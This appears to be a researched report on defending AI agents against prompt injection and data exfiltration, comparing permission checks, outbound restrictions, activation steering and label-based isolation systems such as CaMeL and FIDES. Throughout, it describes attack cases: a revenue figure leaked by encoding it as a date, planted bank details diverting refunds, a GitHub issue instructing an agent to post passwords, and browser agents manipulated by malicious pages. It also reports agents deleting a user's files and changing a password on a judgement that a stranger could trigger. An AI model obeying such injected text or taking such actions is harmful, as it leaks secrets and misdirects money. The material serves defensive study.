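A filter that scans outgoing mail for revenue figures would miss one encoded as a date. The day of the month can carry up to log₂ 31 ≈ 5 bits, enough to reveal a number from 1 to 31. Screening Bob's message is also unreliable, because Alice's manager might openly ask for the same figure. The two requests differ in who is asking, so Bhatt and colleagues base the decision on the recipient's identity. Because Bob isn't allowed to read the revenue report, the assistant must leave it out of the context or, if Alice reviews the drafts, get her explicit consent to use it.

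The example shows how such an attack would work, but Bhatt and colleagues give no success rate. Their case for the rule doesn't depend on one, because a document that never reaches the model can't influence the date. This holds only if the permission check covers everything the assistant retrieves, including old emails.

The rule makes the assistant somewhat less useful. Suppose each of five recipients may read 60% of the company's documents. If their permissions were independent, all five could read only about 8% of the documents (0.6⁵). Colleagues on one team usually have similar permissions, so the real share would be higher, but each added recipient can only shrink it.

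External recipients are even harder to handle. The supplier who asks about an overdue invoice is entitled to know what its own contract says, but it has no account in the company's document store, so a strict check would withhold the contract and the agent couldn't answer. The company would have to record which documents each supplier may see, or the clerk would have to consent each time. Frequent consent requests would bring back approval fatigue. A useful request also has to name the document, because Alice would probably refuse to share the Project X revenue report with Bob but would have no reason to refuse a request that showed only "7 May".

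Liu's memory experiment applies the same rule to facts an assistant has learned. Each fact carries its audience, the people present when the assistant recorded it, and may enter the context only if

V ⊆ A

where V is the set of people in the current conversation and A is the fact's audience. A summary of several facts gets the intersection of their audiences. If the software can't identify someone in the conversation, it admits only public facts. The high recall in the experiment doesn't measure what the rule costs, because it counts only evidence that the people present were entitled to. A question whose answer lies in a forbidden document still goes unanswered.

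Bhatt and colleagues also apply the rule to fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a company's own documents. A person may use the fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data. Microsoft offers a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product. If no fine-tuned model is permitted for everyone in a conversation, the system must use a general public model, which has less information about the company.

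### Models as enforcers of permissions

A simpler design would tell the model who is asking and what they may see, and rely on it to refuse requests outside those permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about databases. Each database had four roles, ranging from full access to access to a few harmless tables, and models were asked either to write a query or to refuse. The paper compared a single model that handled both queries and refusals, a pair in which a second model checked the first one's query, and models fine-tuned on examples of permitted and forbidden requests.

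The table shows some of the better results on two collections of databases, Spider and the more complex BIRD, with the published scores converted into two kinds of error.

| Method | Databases | Forbidden requests allowed | Refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one step with examples | Spider | 17.2% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a second model checking | Spider | 13.8% | 10.7% |
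| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on Spider | Spider | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one step with examples | BIRD | 27.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a second model checking | BIRD | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on Spider | BIRD | 19.3% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning worked well on familiar databases and poorly on new ones. Every method was also less reliable with longer policies, which large companies are likely to have. With a second model checking, the F1 score for refusals, which balances wrongful and missed refusals, fell from 0.90 for short policies to 0.69 for long ones.

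These are small, older models, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the correct answers used to grade the models came from an ordinary program that compared each query's tables and columns with the role's permissions. A company with such a program can use it instead of a model to decide whether to allow a query.

A model's judgement would be more useful where no simple program can decide, such as when one document mixes permitted and restricted facts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, address this case by altering the model's internal activations while it writes. They ran the same questions with and without a statement of the user's permissions and recorded how the activations changed. Most of the change lay along a few directions. In a model with 3,584 internal dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of it. PERMIT projects each activation h onto a small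 set of such directions, adjusts the result for the user's permission level and adds the difference back:

h′ = h + αRᵀ(z̃ − z)

Here R projects onto the chosen directions, z = Rh is the original projection, z̃ is the adjusted one and α sets the strength.

In tests on medical-system records where the restricted facts were already in the context, Llama 3.1 8B leaked them in 96.8% of cases when it was not told about the restrictions, in 9.0% when the prompt stated the restrictions, and in none with PERMIT. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 97.0%, 42.2% and 2.5%. Qwen's answers were also much more accurate with PERMIT than with the restrictions in the prompt.

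When an attacker told the Llama model to pretend that the user was an administrator, the leak rate was 1.0% with PERMIT and 14.0% with the written rule. This is a good result, but the attack was simple, and experiments by Nasr and colleagues showed that defences that hold against fixed attacks often fail against attacks adapted to them. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and describe PERMIT as a supplement to access control. A hospital could reasonably use it to reduce accidental oversharing, but would still need another barrier between receptionists and records they must never see.

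### Fixed checks, learned filters and permitted documents

The survey by Liu and colleagues finds the same divide across other defences. In one study, permission rules inside the database engine cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Filters that infer permission from language do less well. One AI filter for user roles scored 0.89, below the 0.93 to 0.94 of a simple fixed filter. A filter for confidential projects caught only about 74% of relevant queries when users didn't mention the project by name.

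A fixed check depends on the quality of its permission labels. Liu and colleagues removed the labels from 12.5% of the documents in their own test system and let it treat unlabelled documents as open. Models then copied long passages from forbidden documents in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed would stop this leak, but users would lose access to an eighth of the archive until someone labelled it.

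Even perfect labels don't control what happens to a document that the user is allowed to read. The clerk is allowed to read every supplier's contract, so her agent can quote one supplier's discount to another. EchoLeak likewise stole data that the victim was entitled to see. Only 16 of the 118 defence papers in the survey consider an authorised user as the attacker. Such a user might subscribe to a commercial archive and try to copy it through the assistant, one question at a time.

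Preventing the model from quoting a permitted document is not enough to protect its contents either. With Liu and colleagues' filter for copied passages switched on, human reviewers judged that 38.9% of one model's answers still gave away substantial content, down from 66.7% without it. Testing with only one question can miss such leaks. The attacker who recovered nearly half of another model's hidden facts with three questions had recovered only 3.3% after the first.

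Mu and colleagues add that a model can infer a secret from fragments that look harmless. For example, an employee may be allowed to see that the company has hired merger lawyers, that the finance director is flying to Oslo and that the board has moved its meeting. An assistant that retrieves all three facts might infer that a takeover is coming, even though no document the employee can read mentions one.

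### Fetching less

Permission checks still let the agent retrieve any permitted document, so the company also has to limit how many the agent collects. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends least privilege to the data a tool returns, so the model receives only the output it needs and software redacts sensitive fields.

The earlier example assumed that 5% of the chunks the clerk can access are sensitive and that each surplus chunk is an independent random draw. The same assumptions apply here, and the task needs two ordinary chunks. The company could fetch four chunks instead of ten, or it could hold sensitive records back from ordinary searches, using labels that miss one sensitive chunk in ten.

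| Search | Surplus chunks | Chance of a sensitive chunk in the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Ten chunks from everything the clerk may read | 8 | 34% |
| Four chunks from everything the clerk may read | 2 | 10% |
| Ten chunks, sensitive records held back | 8 | 4% |
| Four chunks, sensitive records held back | 2 | 1% |

Fetching fewer chunks raises the risk of missing an amendment that changed the due date. The agent could start with four chunks and search again if they don't answer the question, which would keep most searches small. Holding back sensitive records gives more protection in this example without narrowing ordinary searches, but someone has to label the records.

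When a task needs a held-back record, the agent can request it separately. The model must not be able to approve the request itself, because an injected instruction could have prompted it, like the one in the EchoLeak email to retrieve the most sensitive item in the context. Software could show the clerk the name of the record and the person she is writing to, and wait for her answer. She is more likely to read such requests if they are rare.

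When data is structured, the developer can choose which fields a tool returns. The supplier register's tool could return the payment terms and leave the other 29 fields in the database. It could also calculate the date the invoice fell due and return only that, so that no contract text enters the context. As with other narrow tools, each kind of question then needs its own software.

Free text is harder to cut down. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists redaction, which removes sensitive details, and pseudonymisation, which replaces them with stand-ins such as "Supplier 14". *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) argues for protecting documents before they enter the index, because later filtering can't fully remove the risk once the raw text reaches the model. This also protects the text from whoever runs the index.

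Liu and colleagues report that replacing names and other identifying details can cut the share of relevant documents a search finds by up to 35%. One adaptive method still had leakage rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on questions about the Enron emails. The clerk's software would also have to turn "Supplier 14" back into a name before sending the reply.

These measures don't help when the task requires a passage that is itself secret. If the clerk asks for one supplier's discount, the agent has to fetch it, and the company must then control where that information can go.

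### Restricting outbound paths

A company can enforce outbound restrictions in the network or in the application that displays the agent's answers, without relying on the model. Each restriction blocks only one kind of outbound path.

| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved destinations only | Requests to a server the attacker runs | Attackers' accounts on approved services, and approved services that pass requests on |
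| Cached search and browsing | Live requests to an attacker's website | Injected text in the stored pages, and any live request for a page that isn't stored |
| No automatic image loading | Data in an image's address, sent when the answer appears | Links that the user clicks |
| Approved recipients for email | Messages to strangers | Secrets in messages to people the agent is supposed to write to |

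Lists of approved destinations have the best-documented gaps. EchoLeak sent its data through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list, and PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's account at Anthropic. A shorter list helps, but a rule covering accounts as well as domains would be better. For example, a company could allow uploads to a file service only with the company's own key. To enforce this, its software must be able to check which key the agent is using, but encryption normally hides the key from the network.

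With cached browsing, the agent reads stored copies of web pages, so the website's owner doesn't learn which page it opened. This would have defeated Paul's alphabet of links, which revealed a name only if his server received a request for each letter. The stored copy may be out of date, and the company that runs the cache still sees every request. If the cache fetches missing pages on demand, an attacker can use addresses it has never stored, and the requests will reach the attacker's server again.

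OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting introduced in February 2026 for people at high risk of attack, limits browsing to cached content, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off some tools that an attacker could use to send data out. In a company's account, administrators choose which connected apps, and which actions within them, stay available. These limits are fixed, so they hold even when an injection succeeds. But a cached page or an uploaded file can still bring hostile text into the context. An injection could make an answer misleading, or cause ChatGPT to misuse any app that an administrator has left on.

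Stripe routes outbound traffic through Smokescreen, a proxy (a server that relays connections) that it has released as open source. Smokescreen refuses connections to internal addresses, so an outsider can't use it to probe Stripe's own systems, and operators can give each program its own list of permitted domains. A refund agent's list could contain only the payment provider's domain. If injected text made the agent write code to contact another server, the proxy would still block the connection, provided the agent had no other route to the internet. A proxy that relays encrypted traffic without decrypting it can check the destination but not the contents, so it can't detect stolen data being sent to an approved service.

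Bob's attack on Alice gets past all of these restrictions. The assistant opens no website, loads no image, and writes only to Bob, whom Alice wanted to answer. Only the rule about recipients' permissions, applied before the search, would keep the revenue figure out of the reply.

Outbound restrictions also do little to prevent damage within services the agent is allowed to use, such as Comet's deletion of files from a Google Drive that its user had connected. The refund agent could still send the coat buyer £480 even if it had no access to private documents or the web and could contact only the payment provider.

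## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions: isolation and information-flow control

The coat buyer's message works because the model that reads it also decides whether to pay. Spending caps and network restrictions limit the damage but don't separate those two jobs. Isolation does, so the model choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. Information-flow control adds software that records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks those records before every tool call. These checks can stop both unauthorised actions and leaks.

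### Planning before reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering a consequential action even if an attacker fools the model. All six make an agent less flexible, and they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

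In the most restrictive design, the action selector, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot built this way could send customers a link to their last order or to the password settings, and nothing in the order record could influence the model.

A plan-then-execute agent can do more. It lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and software then makes those calls. If the clerk asks the agent to email today's schedule to her manager, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the manager's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient.

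The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a message, ordinary software stores the address in a variable, and the privileged model refers to the variable by name. The software fills in the address only when it runs the tool call.

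When the plan depends on what the text contains, the quarantined model can return a value in a fixed form, such as a number or a yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects a month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can make that model classify it as an invoice, but it can't make the agent email other files.

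Even a short answer can cause a large loss. The shop could safely ask the quarantined model whether a message requests a refund, since a wrong answer would waste only a little time. But if it asked whether the coat had been returned, a false "yes" would get the buyer a £480 refund.

The shop has a further difficulty because its customers write to the agent directly. For a chatbot that quotes prices, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the customer's message from the context once the model has turned it into a database query. This removes an injected demand for a large discount before the model writes the quote.

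### A safe plan with a hostile argument

A fixed plan controls which tools run, but not everything that goes into them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the hostile calendar entry could still rewrite the body of the email to the manager.

The same gap can misdirect payments. In the lamp fraud, someone had planted a new account number in the courier's delivery notes. A sensible plan would look up the order, find the account to pay and issue the refund. If the quarantined model takes the account number from the delivery notes, the software follows the plan exactly and pays the thief. The privileged model can't detect the problem because it never sees the number.

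To prevent this, the software has to record that the account number came from the courier's notes and keep that record attached to the number as it passes from one step to the next.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

In information-flow control, every value has a label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each label two parts, which can be written (t, S). Here t is either trusted or untrusted, and S is the set of people who may read the value. When the agent derives a new value from two others, the label of the result is

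(t₁, S₁) ⊔ (t₂, S₂) = (min(t₁, t₂), S₁ ∩ S₂)

where untrusted counts as lower than trusted. The trust half works like Biba's low-water mark, and the secrecy half keeps only the people who may read both values, as in Liu's memory experiment.

The model's context also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. Whatever the model writes gets that label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the output.

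Before each tool call, software outside the model applies two rules:

- A tool with consequences may run only if the decision to call it came from a trusted context and its important arguments are trusted.
- A tool that sends data out may run only if R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people who may read the data.

The second rule only stops the agent from sending information to people who aren't entitled to it. An injection can still steer the agent. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let an outbound tool run if it meets either rule. The clerk can then have the agent send a confidential figure to an outsider if she gives the order herself before any untrusted text enters the context.

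### One task under the two rules

Suppose the clerk asks her agent to answer an email from Supplier A about an overdue invoice. The email claims that A has changed banks, and it asks the agent to update the supplier register and share the terms the company gives Supplier B. Suppose also that the model obeys both requests, which is the worst case.

| Step | Software's decision | Context afterwards | Who may read the context |
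|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clerk's request | Allow | Trusted | Anyone |
| Read A's email | Allow | Untrusted | The clerk and A |
| Change A's bank details in the register | Refuse, because the context is untrusted | Untrusted | The clerk and A |
| Search the contracts, which returns A's and B's | Allow | Untrusted | The clerk |
| Email B's terms to A | Refuse, because A may not read them | Untrusted | The clerk |

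The software stops the unauthorised write and then the leak, and neither refusal depends on the model recognising an attack.

The same rules also block legitimate replies. After the fourth step, the agent can't email A even the invoice's due date, because B's contract is in the context. If the search had returned only A's contract, A would have been allowed to read everything in the context, and the agent could have sent the reply. Over-fetching would therefore block legitimate emails, which a company is likely to notice sooner than a leak.

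The untrusted label is harder to avoid. As under Biba's policy, an agent that reads A's email cannot change the register for the rest of the session, and an agent that reads widely may end up being allowed to do almost nothing.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES, the best-known systems of this kind, slow the spread of labels by adding the dual LLM pattern. Untrusted text stays in variables, so it doesn't change the label of the main model's context.

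Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and permitted readers.
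4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

In the lamp fraud, the record for the account number would list the courier's notes as its source. A policy that accepts payees only from the original payment would deny the refund.

CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, according to Kolluri and colleagues. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. Its main model may read a variable's contents, but the context then takes on the variable's label. FIDES can also label a value with its type, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text. Allowing the untrusted answer is safe only if a wrong one would do little harm, as with the question about the returned coat.

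#### How FIDES performed on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They used GPT-4o and one type of attack, which names the tools the attacker wants the agent to use. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding cases the researchers thought AgentDojo had misjudged, and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

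| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments, and adding label checks cut this to 42%. FIDES with checks completed 50%, so hiding untrusted text in variables recovered only a small part of the loss. Much of the remaining loss came from the model's mistakes. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better.

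The zeros in the table are a different kind of evidence from a low attack success rate against a model, because software blocks the forbidden calls regardless of the model's output. An attacker therefore gains nothing from better wording. The attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence would have to exploit a mislabelled source or a harmful action that the policy permits.

This test could hardly have revealed such gaps, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if AgentDojo plants an attack there, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly. The researchers say the policies in the test also didn't check tool arguments. They removed some cases too, including attacks that altered a message's text without changing what the agent did. The zeros therefore don't show that FIDES, with these policies, would stop the lamp fraud.

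The rules also don't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent writes to the company's lawyers only when a contract contains a penalty clause, anyone who sees that it wrote to them learns that the contract has one. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require forbidding almost every outward call after the agent has read anything secret.

Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, although the GPT-4o figures for FIDES show a larger loss. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that CaMeL has passed peer review and FIDES has not. They advise more caution about conclusions in this area than in better-established ones.

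### Tasks that consist of following someone else's instructions

Many of FIDES's failures occurred because it blocks certain actions by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

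In these tasks, the user wants the agent to follow instructions in someone else's text. A genuine bill and a forged one can look the same, and both should be labelled "untrusted", but the user can still vouch for a particular document. Prudentia, a later system built by several of the FIDES researchers and described by Kolluri and colleagues, includes this option.

Suppose a colleague outside the company emails the clerk a list of ten jobs that each need a consequential tool call. Prudentia can ask the clerk to endorse the email. If she does, the software relabels it as trusted, and the agent can do all ten jobs after asking her once instead of ten times. Prudentia also gives the main model the labels and policies so that it can account for them when planning.

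Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of label checks by comparing a protected agent that never asks for help with an unprotected one. Real agents often need approval before consequential actions, so they consider it fairer to measure how much an agent can do without asking. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential call completed 24.3% of tasks unaided, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the tasks each completed) but finished slightly fewer tasks.

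Endorsement is a good answer to the complaint that labels are too burdensome, provided that people review the remaining requests carefully. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop every hostile call, but most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. Endorsement should help people pay attention by reducing the number of requests, but it also makes each approval matter more. If the clerk overlooks one planted line among the ten jobs, her single approval authorises that line too.

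Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a test with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. None of the 84 attacks succeeded with any of the four models, whereas attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. However, the user's tasks were unusually easy to isolate from untrusted text, because the agent only had to upvote a post or leave a comment and could do either without reading what anyone had written.

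### Labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), uses the example of an agent that sorts GitHub issues, much like Cline's. In the example, a planted issue contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment.

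In Microsoft's documentation, the software then labels the issue untrusted and the password file private. The agent may read the file, but the comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment. If the issue had instead contained an instruction to overwrite a file in the repository, the software would have blocked that too, because the writing tool doesn't accept an untrusted context. A developer can have the software refuse such calls, refer them to a person, or let them through and record what it would have blocked. Before enforcing the rules, a company can use the last option to see how many legitimate calls they would block.

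The documentation describes three secrecy levels: public, private and user identity. These are too coarse for the clerk because the contracts with A and B would both be private. An email tool limited to public data couldn't quote A's own contract to A, and a tool that accepts private data could send B's terms to A. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes labels that can hold a list of permitted readers, which is what this task needs.

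#### When a label is wrong

A missing or wrong label can defeat the whole scheme. Microsoft warned in its announcement that the software treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. The documentation lists a safer default, untrusted and public, so developers should check which default their version uses.

The safer default fails closed for trust but not for secrecy, although the documentation describes it as failing closed. An unlabelled web search can't lead to a privileged action, because its results count as untrusted. But an unlabelled salary database counts as public, so the agent could send its contents anywhere that accepts public data. A default that failed closed for both would treat unlabelled data as untrusted and secret, but it would also block many harmless messages until someone labelled the tools.

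Labels can also be wrong because the developer misjudged who controls a field. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES flagged a payment as suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password, and the checks allowed this because the amount was labeled trusted. In a real bank, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the password change.

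### The work of writing policies

Someone has to decide which tools have consequences, which arguments must be trusted and who may read each kind of data. The shop could probably do this by hand for its four tools. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) think setting policies by hand becomes impractical when users can install many third-party tools, because each new tool needs its own policy.

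Using Python makes CaMeL easier for developers to work with, but Python programs are hard to analyse before they run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this to features such as dynamic typing, which lets a variable hold different kinds of data at different times, and argues that they prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. *CaMeLoT* proposes checking the plan in advance with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events.

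An alternative is to have a second model judge each tool call. In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares the proposed call with the user's request and a short record of earlier steps, without reading the raw outside text. It checks whether the tool, the goal and the arguments all fit. If they don't, it explains why and the agent tries once more. Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and a 1.45% loss in task completion.

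That is a far smaller loss than with FIDES, but AgentVisor doesn't provide the same protection. It was tested only against hand-written attacks, and its decisions depend on a model's judgement. The record it reads includes short summaries of tool results, which an attacker might be able to influence. A company could reasonably use such a judge for ordinary actions and keep strict label rules for payments.

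### Judgement and dishonest tools

Even perfect labels would leave two problems, according to Qu and colleagues. They define "intent-to-execution integrity" as the combination of four conditions:

- **Instruction integrity:** every action comes from an instruction by the real user, or from a source the user told the agent to follow.
- **Data flow integrity:** data reaches only the places its origin permits.
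- **Judgement integrity:** hostile text doesn't distort the agent's conclusions.
- **Tool integrity:** each tool does only what its description promises.

In their assessment, CaMeL fully enforces the first two conditions and neither of the others.

Judgement is hard to protect because the agent has to read the text to do its job. Suppose the shop lets its agent give £20 of credit to customers who have had a bad experience. The only evidence may be the customer's own description of what happened, so the shop can't hide it from the model that decides. A customer who adds that managers always approve such cases may sway the decision without giving the agent any instruction.

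Qu and colleagues state the condition as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the material it must read and δ an addition that shouldn't affect the answer. The remark about managers is such an addition, so the decision should be the same with or without it. The formula states the goal clearly but gives no way to reach it. To test an agent against it, someone must first know which additions are irrelevant, and for a customer's complaint that may be a matter of opinion. Qu and colleagues present the condition as an ideal and don't claim that any current system meets it.

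A more practical problem is that CaMeL and FIDES both assume tools behave as described. A tool that claims to generate images could also copy the user's login keys to a stranger's server, and the labels would show only a request for an image. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted hundreds of malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public collection, and an audit that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 agent add-ons. A sandbox can limit what a bad tool reaches, but the tool can still misuse the access it needs for its advertised job.

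The four conditions make a useful checklist because a strong result on one does not make up for a gap in another. Qu and colleagues rated each system by analysing its design and ran no attacks, so the ratings show what a defence is meant to cover, not how well a particular product covers it.

### Origin rules for browser agents

A browser could apply a simple form of information-flow control without hand-written labels, because it already tracks which website each page came from. Browsers have long used this information to enforce the same-origin policy, which limits how a script on one website can use data from another. An agent built into a browser can bypass this policy, because it reads pages from many sites into one context and acts with the user's logins.

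*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes attacks on several agentic browsers. In one, a user asked for a summary of a malicious page, and the agent opened a sign-in link that silently logged the user into the attacker's account, where the user might then have typed private information. Trail of Bits did not name the products because their makers had declined to coordinate the disclosure.

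It proposes that the browser keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation:

- With no origin on the list, the agent may make any request.
- With one origin, it may make requests only to that origin.
- With several, it may make no requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model.

The rule would have blocked the theft of data from one site through another, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It would also block much ordinary use. For example, a shopper who asked the agent to compare coats at two shops couldn't then have it buy the cheaper one. Trail of Bits would count a web search as several origins and allow it only at the start of a conversation. Read literally, the agent could search the web but couldn't open any of the results. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a proposal that needs further research and reports no test of it.

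An origin is also a poor guide to trust on websites where strangers write to one another. Trail of Bits sent a user a malicious Instagram message, and when the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent collected the names of the user's contacts. The agent could then send those names to the attacker through Instagram's chat. The names, the attacker's message and the reply all belong to one origin, so the proposed rule would allow the reply.
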